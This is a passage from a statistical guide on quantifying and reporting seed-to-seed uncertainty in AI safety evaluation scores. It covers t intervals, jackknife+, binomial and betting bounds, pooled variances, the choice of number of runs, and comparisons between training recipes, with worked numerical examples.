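Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, remove seed noise with one extra network instead of averaging many. Their method relies on a theory of extremely wide networks, in which training changes the output in an almost linear way. Let s(x) be the output of the untrained network for input x, s(X) its outputs on the training inputs, and y the training labels. After training, the output is

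s(x) + A(y − s(X)),

where A depends on the inputs but not on the random starting weights. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network on the real data.
2. Reset it to the *same* starting weights and train it on the same inputs, with every label replaced by zero. Its output is s(x) + A(0 − s(X)).
3. Subtract the second output from the first. Everything involving s cancels, leaving A × y.

(Zero is the average output of an untrained network under their method of choosing starting weights. For other methods, they replace the labels with that average.)

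The result has no noise from the starting weights, so ordinary methods can measure the effect of the data. In the *batching* version, Huang and colleagues divide the training data into batches, apply the procedure to each, and compute a t interval from the results. In the other version, they apply the procedure to the original data and to a few bootstrap samples, then use the cheap bootstrap formula. Either version can work with four trained networks, but with so few the t multiplier is 12.71.

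They tested the intervals on artificial data with 128 to 1,024 training examples and 2 to 16 input variables, repeating each of the 16 combinations 100 times:

| Method | Coverage of nominal 95 percent intervals |
| --- | --- |
| Noise correction with batching | 95% to 99% |
| Noise correction with the cheap bootstrap | 97% to 100% |
| Dropout, a common alternative | 86% to 99% |

The cheap bootstrap intervals were wider than the batching intervals in every combination. Coverage was lower in a few experiments on other datasets, which the paper attributes to the guarantee holding only for large samples.

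These results don't carry over to safety training. The networks had 32 neurons per training example in each of two hidden layers. The theory assumes that training uses all the data at every step and runs to completion, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness. In safety fine-tuning, much of the noise comes from the order of the data or from sampled responses, and the correction doesn't remove that noise.

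It also estimates a different quantity, because the corrected output is what an average over unlimited networks would predict. The harmful-response rate of that average isn't the average of the networks' rates. For example, if each of five models fails on a different prompt, a system that uses their majority vote could refuse every harmful request.

### How much the training data adds

Is the effect of the data large enough to justify all this retraining? Jain and Bates measured it in four classification tasks. For most tasks they made 25 randomly reweighted versions of the training data and trained 25 networks with different seeds on each, 625 in total. For ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, they used 10 of each. They split the uncertainty in individual predictions into a part from the data and a part from the seeds:

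| Task | Data part divided by seed part |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 |
| News articles, with a fine-tuned language model | 0.37 |
| Skin lesions, with only 900 training images | 0.66 |

The seed part was larger in every task. The true ratios may be smaller still, because averaging 25 networks leaves 1/25 of the seed variance in each average, where it looks like an effect of the data. Correcting for this would lower the CIFAR-10 ratio to about 0.07 and the ImageNet ratio to about 0.20. The study measured uncertainty as mutual information, which is approximately proportional to variance when the networks' predictions are close together. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) also found that the randomness of training dominated for most inputs in a taxi dataset, and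 that retraining with new seeds largely missed the uncertainty from limited data.

Jain and Bates suggest that someone who wants more certain predictions may do better to train more networks than to collect more data. But averaging over runs reduces only the seed variance. If the data variance is a third of the seed variance v, as it roughly was for the news articles, the variance of a five-run mean is v/3 from the data plus v/5 from the seeds. A standard error based only on the five runs would be too small by a factor of about 1.6 for a claim about new training data. None of the four tasks involved a safety score, for which the ratio could be quite different.

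Jain and Bates also tried influence functions, which need no retraining. An *influence function*, much like the infinitesimal jackknife, estimates how a trained network would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. On a small digit-recognition network, the resulting uncertainty estimate was about a tenth of the one from a dropout-based method. They suspect it was so low because a single trained network contains no information about seed noise. Leave-one-out retraining instead overestimates the uncertainty, because it counts seed noise about n times.

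### Jackknife+ predicts a new data point

The *jackknife+* has a guarantee that holds for small samples and almost any learning algorithm, so it may look like a solution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, designed it for a different target, the outcome of one new data point. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the harm rating that a human reviewer would give to a response. The method works as follows:

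1. Leave out each training example in turn, train a model on the rest, and record its error on the omitted example.
2. For a new response, take each model's predicted rating and both subtract and add that model's recorded error.
3. For a 95 percent interval, start near the 5th percentile of the lower values and end near the 95th percentile of the upper values.

If the nominal level is 1 − α, the interval contains the new rating with probability at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 95 percent interval has at least 90 percent coverage. This guarantee requires that the data points be exchangeable and that the algorithm not depend on their order. Barber and colleagues usually observed coverage close to the nominal level, but they constructed cases where it is hardly better than 1 − 2α. The ordinary jackknife, which centers its interval on the prediction of the model trained on all the data, has no such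 guarantee. Its coverage can be zero if the algorithm always predicts worse with n examples than with n − 1.

The guarantee does not cover a safety score averaged over runs. The method calculates its errors from observed outcomes, and nobody observes the seed mean. It also produces prediction intervals, which stay wide however many ratings the developer collects. The same is true of split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes. Split conformal prediction trains one model on half the data and measures its errors on the other half. Its nominal 95 percent interval has at least 95 percent coverage, but again only for one new data point.

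The ordinary jackknife interval regains a guarantee if the algorithm is *stable*. Barber and colleagues call an algorithm (ε, ν)-stable if leaving out one training example changes its prediction for a new point by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − ν. Widening the interval by ε on each side then gives coverage of at least

1 − α − 2√ν.

For example, a method that averages the 10 most similar of 1,000 training examples is stable with ε = 0 and ν = 0.01, because a given example is among those 10 only 1 percent of the time. Even so, the formula guarantees only 75 percent coverage for a nominal 95 percent interval.

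Amann, Leeb and Steinberger (2025), in *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability*, proved that the jackknife and jackknife+ become equivalent in large samples when the algorithm is stable. They also showed that this condition is essentially necessary for the ordinary jackknife. Their results extend to algorithms with random steps, such as neural network training, but seed noise then reduces stability because it changes the prediction whenever the developer retrains.

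A network can be stable enough for these prediction intervals but far too noisy for a leave-one-out standard error. Seed noise of 0.1 points hardly matters when predicting ratings that vary by 10 points. With 1,000 training examples, the same noise would produce a jackknife standard error of 3.2 points.

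## Choosing an interval, a number of runs and a way to report them

Few developers can afford to retrain a model hundreds of times on altered data, so they usually have to decide how to report the uncertainty in just five scores. With five runs, no interval for the mean over seeds is both narrow and reliable for every training recipe. The developer can assume a shape for the distribution of scores, assume only that scores lie between 0 and 100 percent, use evidence from other recipes, or report a quantity that is easier to estimate than the mean.

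### Starting from the t interval

The t interval is a sensible default for the seed mean. It is exact when scores are normally distributed, and readers can recompute it from the five scores with a table and a calculator. In the example, it runs from 0.9 to 15.1 percent. A developer who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5 percent error probability on the upper side, which lowers the multiplier from 2.78 to 2.13 and gives a limit of 13.4 percent. The developer must decide to do this before seeing the scores.

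Taking logarithms of a lopsided set of rates before computing a t interval gives an interval for the *geometric* mean, not the seed mean. For rates of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 percent, the geometric mean is 6.9 percent, and the interval, converted back to percentages, runs from 3.3 to 14.1. It is narrower than the t interval for the raw rates and can't go below zero. But if the logarithms are normal, the geometric mean equals the median, and the seed mean is higher. The method also fails if any run scores zero.

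Neither version helps when the sample doesn't include a rare bad run. The t interval contained the seed mean only 41 percent of the time for the recipe that fails one time in ten.

### The median run and the next run

The lowest and highest scores give an interval for the population *median*, the score that half of all runs would fall below. It needs no assumption about shape. Each run has a probability of one half of landing above the median, so all five do so with probability 1/32, and all five land below it with the same probability. The range therefore contains the median with probability

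1 − 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 93.75 percent

for any continuous distribution. (Ties can only raise this figure.) In the example, the range is 4 to 18 percent. Six runs would give 96.9 percent. With ten runs the developer can drop the two extremes and use the second-lowest and second-highest scores, which contain the median 97.9 percent of the time.

The guarantee holds, but the median is often the wrong quantity to estimate for safety. The recipe that fails one time in ten has a median of 2 percent but a mean across seeds of 7.8 percent.

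The same range contains the score of the *next* run much less often. If the runs are exchangeable, the next score is equally likely to have any rank among the six. It falls outside the range of the first five only if it is the lowest or the highest, so it falls inside with probability 4/6, or 67 percent. With K runs the probability is (K − 1)/(K + 1), which reaches 95 percent at 39 runs. An upper limit alone needs only 19 runs to reach 95 percent, because the next run is no worse than the worst so far with probability K/(K + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the general version for any exchangeable scores. Ties can only raise these probabilities.

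If the scores are normal, a prediction interval can reach 95 percent with any number of runs from two upward:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K).

The 1 under the root accounts for the next run's own variation, and the 1/K accounts for the error in the estimated mean. In the example, the half-width is 2.776 × 5.70 × √1.2 = 17.3 points, so the interval is −9.3 to 25.3 percent, or 0 to 25.3 after cutting off the impossible negative values. The interval for the mean was less than half as wide. Adding runs never brings the prediction interval's half-width much below 1.96 standard deviations.

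### When each run passes or fails

Sometimes the developer cares only whether a run stays under a limit, such as 10 percent harmful responses. If a proportion p of all runs would fail, then K independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The exact binomial bound is the p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/K).

After five clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that a run produces an unsafe model is 45 percent. A recipe with that failure rate would still give five clean runs about one time in twenty. Getting the bound below 5 percent takes 59 clean runs, and below 1 percent takes 299.

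One of the five example runs is over the limit, so the exact two-sided interval for the failure rate is 0.5 to 71.6 percent. That interval gives almost no information about the rate, but its width makes this clear. The jackknife standard error of 20 points would make the estimate look much more precise.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* applies the same calculation to test cases instead of runs. It examines whether two versions of a deepfake detector would make the same decisions on real videos. Even if the two versions agreed on all 140 real videos in the test set, they could still disagree on up to 2.1 percent of real videos in general.

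The developer has to choose the limit before seeing the scores. Otherwise, they could easily set it just above the worst run's score and report five passes. The same mathematics also applies to the worst observed score, with no need to choose a limit in advance. Here that score is 18 percent, so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 45 percent of future runs would score above it.

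After 19 runs, the chance that the next run is worse than all of them is 5 percent, averaged over repetitions of the whole experiment. After 59 runs, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at most one run in twenty would be worse than anything seen. The second claim takes more runs because it is stronger.

| Runs | Range contains the median | Range contains the next run | Next run no worse than the worst so far | Failure rate still possible after no failures |
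| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 67% | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 82% | 91% | 26% |
| 19 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| 39 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 97.5% | 7% |
| 59 | Over 99.9% | 97% | 98% | 5% |

### Guaranteed bounds on the mean

A harmful-response rate can't leave the range from 0 to 100 percent, and this is enough for an interval that is valid for the seed mean of every recipe. Hoeffding's is the simplest. Its half-width in percentage points is

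100 × √( ln(2/0.05)/(2K) ),

which is 61 points for five runs. It depends only on K, so five identical scores would get the same error bar as the five in the example.

Anderson's bound, from 1969, does use the scores. It starts from a fact about five independent draws from any distribution: with 95 percent confidence, the true share of runs at or below any given score is at most 51 points lower than the observed share. The least favorable population allowed by this takes 51 percent of the probability away from the lowest scores and moves it to 100 percent. All of the weight on 4 and 5 goes, and about half of the weight on 6. The upper bound on the mean is then

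0.09 × 6 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.51 × 100 = 56.5 percent.

*Betting intervals* take another route. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the seed mean is as high as m. The gambler starts with one dollar, and each run with score x (written as a fraction) multiplies the money by (1 − x)/(1 − m). If the seed mean really is m, this factor averages 1, so the game is fair and the chance of finishing with 20 dollars or more is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore rule out every m at which the gambler would have made 20 dollars. Solving for m gives the upper bound

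1 − ( 0.05 × (1 − x₁) × … × (1 − x_K) )^(1/K).

For the example, the bound is 49.5 percent. It uses the largest stakes the rules allow, which suit scores near zero. A single run at 100 percent would bankrupt the gambler and push the bound to 100 percent, so general-purpose betting intervals use smaller stakes and adjust them as the scores come in.

| Method | 95 percent interval | One-sided 95 percent upper bound |
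| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 0 to 69 | 63 |
| Anderson | 2 to 62 | 56 |
| Betting, largest stakes | 3 to 56 | 50 |
| t interval, for comparison | 0.9 to 15.1 | 13.4 |

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller introduced a family of bounds in 2021, one of which is never looser than Anderson's. But even a better method can't tighten the bound much here. A recipe might score 4 percent with probability 55 percent and 100 percent otherwise. Five runs of it would all score 4 percent about one time in twenty, so a valid upper bound computed from five such scores has to reach the recipe's mean, about 47 percent. The example's scores are all 4 percent or worse, so any valid bound that never falls when a score gets worse must be at least 47 percent for them too.

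The gap between 13 and 50 percent therefore comes from the assumption of normal scores, not from careless mathematics. It narrows with more runs. If twenty runs showed the same pattern of scores, the betting bound would be 21 percent, and with a hundred runs it would be 11 percent.

I would not expect many developers to print "at most 50 percent" next to a mean of 8.

The figure is still worth computing when a release decision depends on the mean across seeds, because it shows which conclusions follow from the five runs alone and which also require assuming a normal distribution.

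### Borrowing the spread from other recipes

Much of the t interval's width at five runs comes from not knowing the standard deviation. A developer who has trained similar recipes before can pool their variances:

s²(pooled) = Σ(Kⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(Kⱼ − 1),

where recipe j had Kⱼ runs and standard deviation sⱼ. The degrees of freedom add up as well, which lowers the t multiplier.

Suppose the developer has four earlier recipes with five runs each, all with a standard deviation of 2 points. Pooling them with the current recipe gives a standard deviation of 3.11 on 20 degrees of freedom, and the interval for the seed mean shrinks from 0.9–15.1 to 5.1–10.9 percent. It shrinks partly because pooling averages the current variance, which the bad run inflated, with four smaller ones. Pooling assumes that all five recipes have the same seed noise, and the scores are strong evidence against this. The current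 variance, 32.5, is about eight times the earlier one, which would happen less than once in a thousand times if the assumption held and the scores were normal.

The contradiction is unusually clear here. With these numbers of runs, a standard deviation 1.7 times the earlier one would still pass the usual 5 percent test.

A *hierarchical model* makes a weaker assumption. It treats each recipe's variance as a draw from a common population of variances, so recipes can differ but extreme values are suspicious. In a standard version, the estimate is a weighted average,

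( d × s₀² + (K − 1) × s² ) / ( d + K − 1 ),

where s₀² is the typical variance of past recipes and d is the weight they deserve, in degrees of freedom. If past recipes were all about equally variable, d is large. If they differed a lot, d is small. With s₀ = 2 and d = 4, the example's standard deviation becomes 4.27 and the interval 3.6 to 12.4 percent. The developer now has to defend d, and has to argue that the new recipe belongs with the old ones. Feng and colleagues more than halved the seed noise in failure disclosure by adding one penalty to the training, so a change of recipe can easily break that argument.

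*The FID Lottery* borrows a spread on a large scale. Its several hundred image generators come in four sizes, and the study scored them at many points in training. The standard deviation between seeds was usually 1 to 2 percent of the average FID, with a median of 1.30 percent. For the mean of N runs, this gives a 95 percent half-width of about

0.0254 × FID/√N.

A laboratory with only one trained model can use the formula to get an error bar, which it couldn't compute from its own data. At an FID of 15, the paper recommends 25 runs to bring the half-width below 0.1, but its formula gives 15 runs. Twenty-five would be about right for the noisiest tenth of the cases.

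The formula becomes less reliable the more the new model differs from the old ones. Across the 76 combinations of size and training length, the relative spread varied from 0.74 to 2.06 percent. Tuning one sampling setting separately for each model and sampling seed reduced the spread from 1.26 to 0.67 percent. The researchers describe 1.3 percent as a target for this one combination of model family, data and metric, and nobody has built a comparable table for safety scores.

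### How many runs to plan

The half-width of an interval for the mean is t/√K standard deviations. For the next run it is t × √(1 + 1/K).

| Runs | Half-width for the seed mean | Half-width for the next run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.98 s | 15.56 s |
| 3 | 2.48 s | 4.97 s |
| 5 | 1.24 s | 3.04 s |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 2.37 s |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 2.14 s |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval for the mean. The next halving takes eight more runs, for a total of 13.

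In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent earns rewards but should keep a measure of unsafe behavior under a limit. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the 95 percent interval was about 90 percent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. The t multiplier alone would produce about the same drop from three seeds to five, even if the scores stayed equally scattered.

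After five seeds, the gains were small on most tasks, and the researchers settled on ten. With ten seeds, the half-width ranged from about 5 percent on the easiest tasks to about 30 percent on the hardest, where an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. On two of the eight tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have known from those three scores alone that the interval was too narrow.

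The study was practical because the simulator runs on graphics processors. A full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and the researchers estimate that the same work would take close to a year with the most widely used earlier benchmark. Language-model developers have no comparable way to save computing time.

To choose the number of runs, K, the developer needs an estimate of the standard deviation, and a small pilot gives a poor one. Suppose the developer wants a half-width of 2 points. If the true standard deviation is 5.70, as estimated in the example, 34 runs are enough. But even if the scores are normal, five runs with a standard deviation of 5.70 are compatible with a true value anywhere from 3.4 to 16.4. The developer would need 14 runs at the low end of that range and about 260 at the high end.

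Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, worked through the same problem for comparisons between reinforcement-learning algorithms. In one of their examples, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations with 80 percent probability takes 17 runs per algorithm. If a five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by 40 percent, which can easily happen by chance, the calculation gives 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs afterward than the formula gives. A 20-run pilot usually exceeds the entire budget for fine-tuning a large model.

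Adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough is not a good alternative, since it tends to stop when the runs agree by chance. Charles Stein found a valid version in 1945. The developer does K₀ pilot runs, computes their standard deviation s₀, and then plans a total of

(t × s₀/h)²

runs, where h is the desired half-width and t still has K₀ − 1 degrees of freedom. The final interval is the mean of all the runs plus or minus h, and its coverage is at least 95 percent for normal scores. With the example as the pilot and h = 2, the total is 63 runs, not 34. The extra 29 are the price of having estimated the standard deviation from five scores.

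### More runs or more prompts?

Prompts are cheap and training runs are expensive, so it is natural to ask whether a longer test could replace some of the runs. For the seed mean on a fixed kind of test, the variance of the mean is roughly

(A + B/n)/K,

where A is the variance between the trained models, B is the noise from a single prompt and n is the number of prompts. If training a model costs C and one prompt costs c, the total cost is K × (C + c × n). The number of prompts that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

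n = √( (B/A) × (C/c) ).

In the example, B is at most 0.08 × 0.92, or 736 squared percentage points, and A is about 31. The best number of prompts per model is about 155 if a training run costs as much as 1,000 prompts, and about 490 if it costs as much as 10,000. The 440 prompts in the example are therefore plenty. Using 4,400 would lower the standard error from 2.55 to 2.49 points, while doubling the runs would lower it to about 1.8.

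*The FID Lottery* found the same pattern in image generation. For one model size, the researchers trained 25 networks and scored ten fresh sets of generated images from each. The FID had a standard deviation of 0.438 across retrained networks and 0.137 across sets of images from the same network. Generating ten times as many images from one network would reduce only the second figure.

*Recall*, the share of real images that have a similar image among the generated ones, showed the opposite pattern. Its standard deviation between networks was 0.28 times its standard deviation between image sets. Each network's score was an average over ten sets, so sampling noise alone would produce a ratio of about 1/√10, or 0.32. The data therefore show no sign that retraining affects recall, and a laboratory that cares about recall should spend its money on evaluation.

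Variation in safety scores can come mainly from the training runs or mainly from evaluation noise. The three jailbreak-resistant models of Yu and colleagues differed by a standard deviation of 0.7 points, most of which could be evaluation noise, so more prompts or a second judge would have been more informative than a fourth run. A claim about harmful requests in general also requires reducing the error from the choice of prompts, which more runs can't do.

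A short repeat evaluation of two or three finished models is usually enough to find out which case applies.

### Comparing two recipes

Suppose the developer tries a second recipe, and its five runs score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 percent. The mean is 3.4, which is 4.6 points better than the first recipe. *Welch's interval* for the difference allows the recipes to have different amounts of seed noise:

x̄₁ − x̄₂ ± t × √( s₁²/K₁ + s₂²/K₂ ).

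The degrees of freedom for t are

( s₁²/K₁ + s₂²/K₂ )² / ( (s₁²/K₁)²/(K₁ − 1) + (s₂²/K₂)²/(K₂ − 1) ).

Here the standard error is √(6.5 + 0.26) = 2.6 points, with 4.3 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.70. The interval runs from −2.4 to 11.6, so the second recipe could be slightly worse. Nearly all of the width comes from the first recipe, and nearly all of that from its bad run, so further runs of the second recipe would hardly narrow the interval.

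A *permutation test*, by contrast, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the two recipes have the same distribution of scores, the ten scores are exchangeable, so each of the 252 ways of splitting them into two groups of five is equally likely. Only 10 of these splits give a difference in means of at least 4.6 points in either direction, and 10/252 is about 0.04. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that such p-values are valid for any number of runs and any shape of distribution.

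The two results are compatible. The permutation test is evidence that the recipes differ in some way, perhaps only in their spread. Welch's interval is for the difference between the seed means, and with one run at 18 percent, five runs are too few to establish whether those means differ.

Small experiments also limit how low a permutation p-value can go. With five runs per recipe the minimum is 2/252, or 0.008, and with three it is 2/20, or 0.10. The sign-flip test on runs paired by seed has a higher minimum, 0.0625 for five pairs.

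A t interval can exclude zero even with only three pairs of runs, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. *When Stillness Looks Fake* trained a deepfake detector either on fakes with unusually still mouths or on fakes with natural mouth motion, using the same three seeds for each. It measured how often the detector found a person's silent clips more suspicious than the same person's speaking clips. Training on the still-mouthed fakes raised this rate by 9.3 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 15.0 that includes variation across seeds. The rate rose in all three pairs, but a two-sided sign-flip test on three pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

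Colas and colleagues compared two sets of runs from the same program, with five seeds in each set, and both Welch's test and the bootstrap found a significant difference. To estimate how often such false alarms occur, they took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups of N runs, and tested the groups against each other. With five runs per group, the bootstrap gave a false alarm about 10 percent of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than the intended 5 percent. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

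With one run per recipe, the only option is to borrow an estimate of the run-to-run spread from other experiments. As a first check, *The FID Lottery* suggests treating any gap below about 2 percent as inconclusive, but that threshold is too lenient. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.3 percent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.84 percent, so two equally good recipes would differ by more than 2 percent over a quarter of the time. Limiting false alarms to 5 percent requires a threshold of about 3.6 percent.

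Comparing many recipes requires wider intervals. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted 5 percent error rate by the number of comparisons. For ten paired comparisons with five pairs each, it raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.78 to 5.60.

### What to put in the report

With few runs, the list of scores is more useful than any interval, because readers can compute the interval they prefer and see whether one run stands apart. Even with many runs, a plot of every score can change how readers interpret the results. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, trained each of their agents with 50 seeds. In one task, an agent could treat a simulated patient's symptoms or start a lasting recovery by visiting a series of sites in the right order. An agent with no memory of the sites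 it had visited earned an average return of 32.0. The plot of individual seeds shows that few had returns near this average. Many were in a tight cluster of low returns, and the rest were spread over much higher values.

The paper therefore also reports the share of seeds that started the recovery in most of their test episodes, which was 50 percent for this agent. It calculates error bars for such shares with Wilson intervals, which are a common approximation to the exact binomial interval. For 25 seeds out of 50, the Wilson interval is 37 to 63 percent.

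The report should also state the stopping rule, because stopping training slightly earlier can change a run's score substantially. In 39 of the 50 copies of another agent, the share of episodes in which the agent started the recovery fell at least once from 90 percent or more to 20 percent or less over the last 20 of 501 checkpoints.

The following table matches the claim to the number of runs:

| Claim | 3 to 5 runs | 10 to 20 runs | 40 runs or more |
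| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed mean | All scores and a t interval; a betting or Anderson bound if a decision depends on it | t interval, with a warning if one run dominates the spread | t interval, with bootstrap-t as a check for skewness |
| Median run | Full range, with its true probability (75% at three runs, 93.75% at five) | Second-lowest to second-highest at 10 runs; sixth-lowest to sixth-highest at 20 | Matching pair of ordered scores |
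| Next run | Normal prediction interval, or the range with its true probability | Worst score so far as a 95% upper limit, from 19 runs | Full range as a 95% interval |
| Share of runs over a limit | Exact binomial interval | Exact binomial interval | Exact binomial interval; 59 clean runs for a bound under 5% |
| Difference between two recipes | All scores and Welch's interval | Welch's interval and a permutation test | Same |
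| The released model | Interval from its own responses | Same | Same |
| New data or checkpoints | No interval from seeds alone | One run for each dataset or checkpoint, then a t interval | Same |

For the running example, a complete statement could read:

> We planned and completed five training runs from one checkpoint, with the same data, code, settings and stopping rule, changing only the seeds. Each trained model answered the same 440 prompts once, and the same judge scored the answers. The harmful-response rates were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 percent. The mean is 8 percent, with a 95 percent t interval of 0.9 to 15.1 percent for the average over seeds. This interval assumes roughly normal scores, which the 18 percent result makes doubtful, and it does not cover new prompts, judges, training data or checkpoints.
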